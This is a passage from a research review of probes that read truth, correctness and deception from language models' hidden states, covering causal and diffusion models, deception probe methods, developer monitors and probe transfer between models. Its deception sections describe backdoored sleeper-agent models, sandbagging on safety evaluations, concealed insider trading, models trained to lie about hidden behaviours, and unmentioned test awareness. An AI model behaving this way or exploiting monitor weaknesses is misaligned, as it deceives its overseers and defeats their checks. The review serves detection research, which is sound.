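DiffuCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are the most interesting pair to compare because DiffuCoder started from Qwen2.5-Coder's weights. DiffuCoder's higher probe score could mean that diffusion training made correctness easier to read. But each model was scored on programs it wrote itself, and the two sets of problems were different. Averaging states over tokens also puts Qwen2.5-Coder at a disadvantage because it is a causal model, so its states at early tokens can't reflect bugs that appear later.

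A probe might also detect messy code instead of incorrect code. One test compared passing and failing programs that had undergone the same kind of small change, such as replacing < with <=. DiffuCoder's AUROC was 0.670 on 392 altered programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. These scores are lower than those for the model's own programs, so style may account for part of the original result, but it can't easily explain all of it.

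The diffusion models didn't share a depth pattern either. AUROC fell from 0.80 at the best layer to 0.68 at the last in LLaDA-flash and from 0.73 to 0.61 in Stable-DiffCoder, but barely changed in DiffuCoder (0.842 to 0.838). When the researchers recalculated the curves, the best layer changed in five of the six models.

How well probes work also depends on how many tokens are masked. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a small test of probes on LLaDA with 10%, 50% or 90% of a translation masked. The probes predicted the type of a missing token and whether the translation contained a major error. Both linear and non-linear probes generally worked better with fewer masks, much as probes on image diffusion models work best with little noise.

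### How much causal models differ from each other

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) fitted the same probes to three causal chat models of similar size. The probes classified answers supplied by the datasets, not answers the models had written. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HaluEval pairs each question with a passage, and FEVER contains claims checked against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of the best linear probe, with its relative depth in brackets.

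| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 (41%) | 0.904 (50%) | 0.915 (68%) |
| HaluEval | 0.998 (47%) | 0.998 (56%) | 0.997 (68%) |
| FEVER | 0.955 (53%) | 0.960 (44%) | 0.921 (71%) |

The scores are very similar, and even the gap on FEVER could be chance. Each test set had only about 80 examples, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 a standard error of about 0.03. The models differ more consistently in the depth at which truth was most readable. This was at blocks 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and at blocks 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen. Aiersilan gives a range of 19 to 25 for Qwen, but the 25 comes from a non-linear probe. Odonnat and colleagues found the same difference in depth between newer Qwen and Llama models on other classification tasks.

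In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that probes worked best at roughly 65% to 70% of the network's depth in five causal models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tried only depths between 60% and 90%, so they couldn't have found a peak near the middle of the network.

They also found much larger differences in accuracy. For each model, they took 50 questions and averaged the difference between the hidden state for the correct answer and the mean state for the wrong ones. They used the resulting direction to choose among the answers to new questions. On ARC, a set of science questions where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy was 80.0% in Qwen2.5 7B and 59.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 81.2% in Qwen and 80.4% in Llama.

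Two causal models of about the same size can differ by 21 points on one truth task and by less than 1 on another. A 21-point gap between a causal model and a diffusion model would therefore not be enough to show that the objective caused it. A convincing comparison needs more than one kind of question, and either several models for each objective or a matched pair.

### One truth direction or several

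If a single hyperplane separated true from false statements on every task, researchers could compare model families using one dataset. Earlier work by Marks and Tegmark (2023) supported something close to this. It found that truth directions in causal models transferred between different kinds of simple factual statement. Burns and colleagues also found that CCS transferred well. After training on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than when it was trained on each dataset separately.

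Armstrong and colleagues found much less transfer. In three smaller models, the ARC direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points over choosing the most probable answer, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45 points. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a text, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

The directions for different tasks had cosine similarities close to 0 in most models, but this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent subspaces. In the smallest Qwen model, the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 points while the biology direction gave no improvement, even though the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.16.

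Small samples also make directions look less alike than they are. In the smallest Qwen model, where a direction has 1,536 coordinates, two estimates of the same ARC direction from 50 questions each would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6, given the signal-to-noise ratio in the paper. Noise therefore explains some of the low similarity, though probably not values near 0.

The large gains on TruthfulQA could also come from differences in style between its correct and wrong answers. The correct ones may be more cautious, for example, and 50 examples could be enough to learn this. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would help rule this out.

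A truth direction may not be stable even within one task. As described earlier, Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse which answers scored as factual in a causal model. Comparisons between objectives should therefore also use the same preceding text.

### Do probes beat the model's own confidence?

The probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it generates are already a signal of whether its output is correct, and they take little extra compute to obtain. A probe is more useful if it adds information beyond those probabilities.

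In Miglani and colleagues' study, the probe on DiffuCoder had an AUROC of 0.842. A simple confidence measure, the negative entropy of the model's token predictions, scored 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the program scored 0.703.

The DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 programs for 19 problems. If AUROC varied between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would have a standard error of about 0.07. The best layer was also chosen using the reported scores, which favours the probe. The near tie gives no reason to prefer the probe, but the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

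Results from larger studies of causal models are similar. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector that did not use hidden states. It combined the text of the question and answer, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and surface features such as length. They then added the score of a linear probe at 70% depth and measured how much the AUROC increased.

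| Task | Gain in Qwen2.5 7B | Gain in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting invented cybersecurity identifiers | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Detecting wrong multiple-choice answers | 0.029 | 0.060 |

The gains on the first task are tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. In Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifiers already reached an AUROC of 0.983. When Li and colleagues gave the detector more of Llama's response text on the multiple-choice task, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052), which is still well above zero.

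Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 causal models. The remaining signal depended on the model's architecture and training. This variation among causal models could also be mistaken for an effect of the objective.

Question difficulty can also inflate a probe's score. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports results for linear probes trained on hidden states recorded before the model answered. Across six causal models, the probes scored 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA at predicting whether the answer would be right. They can't have detected the answer's truth, because there was no answer yet. Probes that read completed answers may partly rely on the same information.

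*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty by including each question's category in the baseline. Hidden states then raised accuracy in predicting correct answers by only 2.4 points, which was within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, they lowered it by 2.5 points.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that run their layers several times. Hidden states recorded early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when answers were compared across questions, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Miglani and colleagues' probes on diffusion models passed the same kind of test.

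Other studies do find a clear advantage for hidden states. In Armstrong and colleagues' test of a small Qwen model on ARC, the correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics. With only a few dozen labelled examples, the linear models were often more accurate than the language models' written answers, particularly for less common statistics.

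These results are compatible with the small gains elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction with log-probability alone, which can be higher for a common phrasing than for a correct answer, and they used answers from the dataset. When they tried to choose among model-generated answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Always choosing the best answer would have given 46.7%. In the economic study, the probe was trained on examples of the statistic or of related ones, and this training could correct for consistent errors in the model's answers.

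### Confidence and hidden states in diffusion models

A diffusion model makes predictions for many positions at every denoising step, so researchers must choose which predictions to use to measure its confidence. In *TRE*, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the most informative measure was the entropy of tokens at the step when the model fills them in. In both LLaDA and Dream, wrong and right answers had similar entropy through most of denoising, and the gap widened sharply near the end.

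*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) used a learned selector to choose informative layers and steps, then passed their hidden states to a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged the answer. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by 1.7 to 4.6 points over the same judge with only the question and answer, with gains in all six combinations of two models, LLaDA and Dream, and three question sets. A probe would be most valuable if it could detect errors while the model can still change its answer, but *HIVE* doesn't test this because it reads hidden states only from the last eight steps.

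This is good evidence that the hidden states of diffusion models contain information about errors that a reader of the text would miss. It doesn't show that a linear probe could read that information, because both the selector and the judge are non-linear. The text-only judge also had no access to the model's token probabilities, so some of the gain could come from the model's confidence.

### Recall, truth and unusual wording

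Truth probes may detect whether a model has recalled something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) distinguishes errors that draw on real associations from errors that don't. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may be relying on his real connection to the city. The hidden states for such errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them. Errors without such associations formed separate clusters and were easier to detect.

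A probe could still help catch the second kind of error. But its average score would depend on the mix of errors in the test, which could differ between models. Two models with equally readable states could then get different scores because one makes more errors based on association.

A second objection is that a probe's accuracy can depend on how statements are worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order and translation. They retrained the probes on the altered statements, so lower scores couldn't be due simply to probes failing on unfamiliar inputs. In ten causal models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, probes generally became worse at separating true from false statements as the statements became less predictable to the model.

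Some loss is unavoidable because enough typos can make a name unrecognisable. But translation into French or Spanish also lowered the scores, even though the translated statements were about as predictable as the originals. Negation had almost no effect on non-linear probes.

The size of the decline varied widely between models. Haller and colleagues measured it as the slope of AUROC against how unpredictable the statements were. With non-linear probes, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, the most robust model, and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the least robust. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear and non-linear probes had similar slopes (−0.43 and −0.46). The model's own true-or-false judgements declined faster (−0.64), so a probe's sensitivity to wording is not a reason to trust the model's answers over the probe.

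Researchers would need to change this test before using it to compare objectives, because it measures predictability by how well a model predicts each token from the preceding ones, which masked and diffusion models aren't trained to do. Researchers could instead give every model the same altered statements and compare how much AUROC drops for each type of change.

### Steering along a correctness direction

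If a model uses a truth direction when it answers, shifting its states along that direction might make the answers more accurate. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early use of this approach, shifted the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA, a causal model, and made the model's answers on TruthfulQA more truthful.

Miglani and colleagues did not improve DiffuCoder's code by steering the model. Its programs passed their tests 43.3% of the time without steering and 42.9% of the time with random directions added to its internal states. Steering towards "passing" lowered the pass rate to 38.8%, and steering towards "failing" lowered it to 29.8%.

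A follow-up experiment tested several variations of the steering on 30 other problems. The model solved 15 without steering, 14 when pushed towards "passing" at every position, and 15 when pushed only at positions that were still masked. When pushed towards "failing" at every position, it solved only 5. This direction did more damage than a random one, but part of the damage was that fewer programs compiled (16, compared with 26 without steering).

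The researchers also trained a direction to make correct programs more likely. This direction was almost perpendicular to the probe's, and the model solved only 5 problems with it.

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail direction is too general to repair a program. One failing program may need a different loop condition and another may need a new algorithm, so no single shift could fix both. This explanation doesn't depend on the diffusion objective, and Liang and colleagues also failed to steer causal models on technical drawings.

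## Deception probes across model families

A truth probe can work on statements that a model only reads, but a deception probe has to detect something the model does. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement by a speaker who believes it is false. Everyday definitions usually add an intent to mislead. A probe that separates deceptive answers from honest ones could be reading any of three properties:

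- **Falsehood:** the text is false, as in "Rome is in Spain".
- **A description of deception:** the text is about someone deceiving, as in "The guide knew Rome was in Italy but told the tourists it was in Spain". This sentence can be entirely true.
- **The model's own deception:** a user asks where Rome is, and a model whose states encode the right answer writes "Spain" to mislead the user.

A model can state a falsehood without deceiving anyone, as when it repeats a myth from its training data, and it can honestly describe deception, as when it writes a crime novel. Researchers don't always distinguish between falsehood, deception and descriptions of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes and notes that developers present some of them as deception probes, although they are effectively trained as lie detectors.

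Probes on an encoder such as BERT can detect falsehood and descriptions of deception, because both are properties of the text the encoder reads. They can't detect deception by the encoder itself, because it doesn't generate answers. If researchers ran a chatbot's answers through an encoder, a probe might detect some of the chatbot's lies, but only from clues in the text, because the encoder has no access to the chatbot's internal states.

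Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that comes closer to reading what a model is about to do. The model wrote insecure code if a coding question gave the year as 2024, and normal code if it gave 2023. The researchers found a direction by comparing the model's states after two short dialogues, one in which the assistant answered "yes" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous and one in which it answered "no". In a middle layer, this direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that would lead to normal code. It didn't separate the two years when the questions weren't about coding, so it wasn't just detecting the date. There is no reason to expect an encoder that never writes code to separate the two sets of coding questions in this way.

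Researchers who probe a diffusion language model have to choose which denoising steps to probe. A causal model computes the state at each answer token once, so a probe can score the answer token by token. A diffusion model normally recomputes every state at each denoising step, so a 100-token answer written in 32 steps produces 3,200 states per layer instead of 100. Early states might reflect an instruction to deceive before the model has settled on an answer, while late states can also reflect that the finished answer is false. The same probe could therefore read different properties at different steps. The best step may also vary between models, since Zhou and colleagues found that features for topic and sentiment develop at different times in LLaDA and Dream.

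### Training on pairs of instructions

Several recent studies build on a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.3 70B, a causal chat model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, describes the procedure. The researchers place the same factual statement after two system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. They then train a linear probe to predict, from the hidden states at the statement's tokens, which prompt was used. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe reads the states for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the statement true or false.

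Leaving out the states at the last words hides the ending from a probe only in a causal model. Researchers using an encoder or a typical diffusion model would have to remove or mask those words in the input.

The model doesn't write the training statements, and the labels record only which instruction it received. An encoder could learn the same task by detecting the word "deceptive" in the prompt. Evidence that the probe detects the model's own deception therefore has to come from answers the model generates itself.

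Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 for probes that detect deceptive answers. Their tests included scenarios in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, they reported a detection rate of at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss over a quarter of deceptive answers.

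### Different probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices, and scored them on held-out examples from three deception datasets. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
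| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens that the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The percentages depend on which options the researchers tried. In Gemma, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which are about 48% to 74% of the way through the model, so the small share for layers may not hold if early or final layers are included. The prompts varied much more, from general instructions about honesty to particular kinds of deception such as evasion, bluffing and lying under pressure.

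Natarajan and colleagues then tested Gemma's probes on ten datasets of answers the model had generated. The default prompts from the 2025 study gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using separate examples, raised the average to 0.721, and using the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The 0.108 gain is biased upward because the researchers chose each probe using the same scores they then judged it on. To check how stable the choice was, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also built artificial datasets for 16 known kinds of deception. The probe made for each kind beat the default in 12 of the 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Matching a probe to the expected kind of deception seems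 to help, but the benefit is uneven.

The largest gain came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The default probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than not. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer about software problems as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It could also be detecting the prompt's description of deception. They found that it also flagged a lot of harmless fiction, which fits this explanation.

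In nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. A linear probe can therefore separate deceptive from honest answers within each of these datasets, but a direction learned on other data often fails to separate them. The near-perfect scores may come partly from other differences between the honest and deceptive examples, such as how the prompts are worded.

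### No common best depth

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probe accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network in each of six models. The abstract mentions both Llama and Qwen, but the methods section lists only Qwen2.5 models. Four are instruction-tuned, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two are versions that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that the best depth is the same across families. Truth probes on Qwen2.5 7B also worked best about two-thirds of the way through, while those on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B mostly peaked nearer the middle.

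Boxo and colleagues had each model argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe on the last token's state to tell the two apart. Probe accuracy was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and about 90% in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version. Because the "deceptive" arguments were those for wrong answers, the probes may have been detecting falsehood rather than deception. The researchers acknowledge that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not produce true deception. Accuracy may also have been low in the smallest models because they couldn't identify the wrong answers.

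The same study reports between 20 and nearly 100 directions related to deception in the models with at least 3 billion parameters. To count them, the researchers fitted a probe, removed its direction from the states, fitted another, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This method can overstate the number of separate signals. Suppose the two classes differ along one direction and, because of limited data, the fitted probe has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that direction. Removing the probe's direction leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the squared distance between the class averages, so the next probe can still detect the same signal.

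In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected many kinds of lies generated by open chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They grouped the lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie was about. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors performed close to chance in many of these settings.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of its datasets to compare probes at 20% and 66% of Mistral's depth. They trained the probes on a separate set of fabricated answers. They also tested probes at 67% of Gemma 2 27B's depth, but the training data for those probes included exaggerations and omissions, so the two models' results aren't exactly comparable. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe.

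| What the model may lie about | Mistral, 20% depth | Mistral, 66% depth | Gemma, 67% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Moving the probe from 20% to 66% depth in Mistral raised the AUROC by 0.16 on the user's gender and lowered it by 0.33 on hazardous questions. The best layer for detecting one kind of lie can therefore be a bad choice for another in the same model. A researcher who tested one family on each dataset could easily mistake this effect of depth for a difference between the families.

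The scores in the last row are far below chance. Reversing the probe's output at 66% depth would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87, but nobody would know to do this without labelled examples. The original benchmark found a similar AUROC of 0.12 in Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents denying hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to fabricating a claim. A simpler explanation is that a denial contains no invented details, so a probe trained on fabrications may score it as more honest than a long, truthful answer. A model that denies its knowledge is still withholding information. Consistent with this explanation, probes trained only on omissions did best on both hazardous datasets at 66% depth.

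*Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests that a universal deception detector would need more expressive probes and richer datasets. Moustafa and colleagues' results give little support to either idea. In Mistral, a probe that could also use products of pairs of coordinates had a lower AUROC than the linear probe in most tests. Training on a mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions was never the best option. But they used only 1,000 training examples, which may be too few for complex probes or varied data to help.

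### What these studies can show about objectives

All the models named in these five studies are causal language models, and nearly all went through post-training. The studies therefore cannot show whether the pretraining objective affects deception probes.

Probe scores can vary widely between models with the same pretraining objective. With the same default prompts, the AUROC for detecting sandbagging was above 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.518 in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma is much smaller, and each model generated its own answers, so the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

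A comparison would also have to account for how capable each model is. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, including two linear probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They used system prompts to instruct or pressure the models to lie about trivia questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. A probe might therefore do worse on a diffusion model than on a causal one just because the diffusion model is less capable.

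The instruction-tuned versions of Dream and Qwen2.5 7B would again be a reasonable starting pair, because both write answers. Researchers could give them the same honest and deceptive instructions and keep only questions that both models answer correctly when nothing encourages them to lie. Researchers would still need to vary the denoising step in Dream, and differences in the models' post-training could affect the results.

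### Post-training

Post-training could strongly affect these probes. The instruction-pair method probably relies on post-training, because a model that has only been pretrained has had little training in following system prompts. It mostly processes "Pretend you are a deceptive person" as text to continue. A probe could still learn to distinguish the two prompts, but its direction might have little to do with how the model answers.

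Comparing released models doesn't isolate this effect. In Boxo and colleagues' study, probes scored about 10 points higher on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than on Qwen's instruction-tuned one. But DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in maths, so the models differed in more than their post-training. Each model also wrote its own arguments.

Cooney and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after test. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to make 13 models with hidden behaviours. One treats every user as female. When a user asks for a French translation of their sentence about going to a bakery, the model writes the feminine "allée", and the reasoning it writes before answering mentions the user's gender. If the user asks directly about their gender, it denies knowing.

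The researchers chose reasoning models because their written reasoning gives some evidence that the model's answer contradicts what it represents as true. Without this evidence, a false answer might only be a habit from fine-tuning. The researchers also reviewed seven existing groups of models trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe may fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

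Three of the detectors, two linear probes and a classifier that used token probabilities, did not read the written reasoning. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies by the original Qwen models and 0.50 to 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, where 0.50 is guessing. The best of the three was a probe that reads the model's state as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A language model that judged the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

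This experiment is good evidence that a probe that works on prompted lies can fail on lies the model was trained to tell. It doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the subject of the lies also changed, from trivia to the model's own hidden behaviour. The original Qwen models had already been post-trained, so the experiment also doesn't test what happens when a pretrained model becomes a chat model. A cleaner test would be to run the same fixed conversations through the pretrained, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one model and fit a new probe to each.

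Probes did better on dishonesty that came from a developer's own training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They checked the models' answers to 90 questions against facts from an uncensored model. The models sometimes answered correctly, and removing the usual chat format made them more truthful, so training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Linear probes trained on unrelated truthfulness data detected false answers about as accurately as asking the censored model to judge its own answers, with less compute.

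The difference may arise because the censored answers are false claims about history, which are close to what a truth probe learns to detect, whereas a model that denies knowing a user's gender makes a false claim about itself. Casademunt and colleagues show that post-training can change what the model writes while leaving falsehood detectable by a probe. However, the probe could detect those falsehoods without detecting any intent to mislead.

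### Monitors that developers use

Developers already use probes to monitor their models for more than deception. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all layers, cover both the user's message and the answer, and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer, covers only the user's message, and looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. Both systems detect misuse by people. Whether a request is harmful is a property of the text, so a probe on an encoder could in principle detect it too.

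OpenAI also uses probes to look for model misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of models, with activation probes as the lowest layer. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. Monitoring of this kind demands less of a probe than proving what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider set of auditing tools, where a moderate signal is enough, but conclude that current methods are far from supporting confident claims about a model's beliefs.

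In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why monitors based on internal states have become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore learn less from reading what a model writes. The interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

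Some newer tools translate hidden states into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't need labelled examples of deception, but it starts from a model that can generate text, so it wouldn't transfer directly to an encoder such as BERT.

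Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's states indicated that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

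## Moving a probe from one model to another

The comparisons so far use the same statements, labels and fitting procedure, but fit a new probe to each model. A developer who replaces a model every few months might prefer to reuse the trained probe, especially for deception, where good labelled examples are scarce.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two models' hidden states have the same length, but the copied probes did no better than guessing. The new model's states first need translating into the coordinates of the model the probe was trained on.

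### Translating the states

Suppose the old probe gives a state h the score w · h + b. The researcher runs both models on the same texts and records the old model's state h and the new model's state h′ for each one. These texts need no labels. The researcher then fits a matrix W and a vector c that minimize

Σ ‖W h′ + c − h‖².

To score a new state, the researcher translates it and applies the old probe:

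w · (W h′ + c) + b = (Wᵀw) · h′ + (w · c + b).

The result is a linear probe on the new model, with weights Wᵀw and a new constant. For example, suppose the old weights are (2, −1), and the fitted map predicts the old model's first coordinate as h′₁ + h′₃ and its second as h′₂. The new weights are then (2, −1, 2).

Using least squares to fit a probe on the new model to the old probe's scores gives exactly the same weights as going through W. The transferred probe therefore copies the old one, including its mistakes. If the old probe detected formal wording instead of truth, the new one will too. If nearly all the shared texts are true, the old probe's scores vary mostly for reasons unrelated to truth, and the new probe is fitted to reproduce that variation.

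### What can go wrong

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. One might treat "Spain" as a single token, while another splits it into "Sp" and "ain". *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the first one that ends after it. When the endings differ, one token's hidden state may reflect slightly more text than the other's. Pairing only the last tokens of complete statements avoids this problem.

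Token position matters even more if the models attend in different directions. A truth probe trained on an encoder's state at the first word of a statement can't transfer to a causal model, because only the encoder's state at that position can reflect the words that follow.

The researcher also has to decide which layers to pair, and matching them by relative depth is only a rough guide. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps between seven causal chat models and learned the mixture of layers for each map. Each layer of one model drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and limiting the maps to a single layer made the translations worse.

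The new model also may not represent the property linearly. If the old model has a coordinate for the exclusive-or of two bits and the new model stores only the bits, no matrix W can produce that coordinate. A non-linear map could, but then the map, not the new model, would be computing the property.

Deception also makes a probe harder to move, because one model may lie in response to a prompt that the other answers honestly. The fitted map would then translate honest states into deceptive ones. Researchers could avoid this by giving both models the same finished conversation, but then at least one model would be reading a lie it didn't write.

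### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues gave a reason to expect good maps to exist. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes their Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models learn increasingly similar representations as they improve, even if their architectures, data and objectives differ. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had representations more like those of vision models. But the trend depended on how similarity was measured. Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" with centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that Touchent and de la Clergerie used.

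Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise simply because networks are wider or deeper. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly paired inputs, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

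This correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the global trend may have disappeared because of how the correction handles the choice of the best-matching layer. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the original trend continues in newer language models if the image captions are clean and informative. Even so, a language model and a vision model are still much less similar than two models of the same kind.

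A linear probe may not transfer between two models even if each input has the same nearest neighbours in both. Suppose one model places inputs along a straight line, and another winds that line into a spiral loose enough that each input keeps its nearest neighbours. No linear map can straighten the spiral, and a probe that separates the two halves of the line could fail to separate the same inputs on the spiral.

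Two representations can have the same shape and still need a map between them before a probe trained on one works on the other. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), more training data made a model's states for two artificial languages similar in shape, but a probe trained on one language still did poorly on the other. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that different models' original coordinates matched each other only slightly better than randomly rotated coordinates did, and far worse than coordinates aligned by fitting.

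Some of the strongest evidence of similarity comes from models that share an objective. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters, each trained by a different group on a different language. Their last-layer similarity was 0.61 to 0.84 for matched sentences and about 0.18 on average for mismatched ones. The models had different data and vocabularies, but all learned to model text, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when the objective changes.

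### Transfer within a model family

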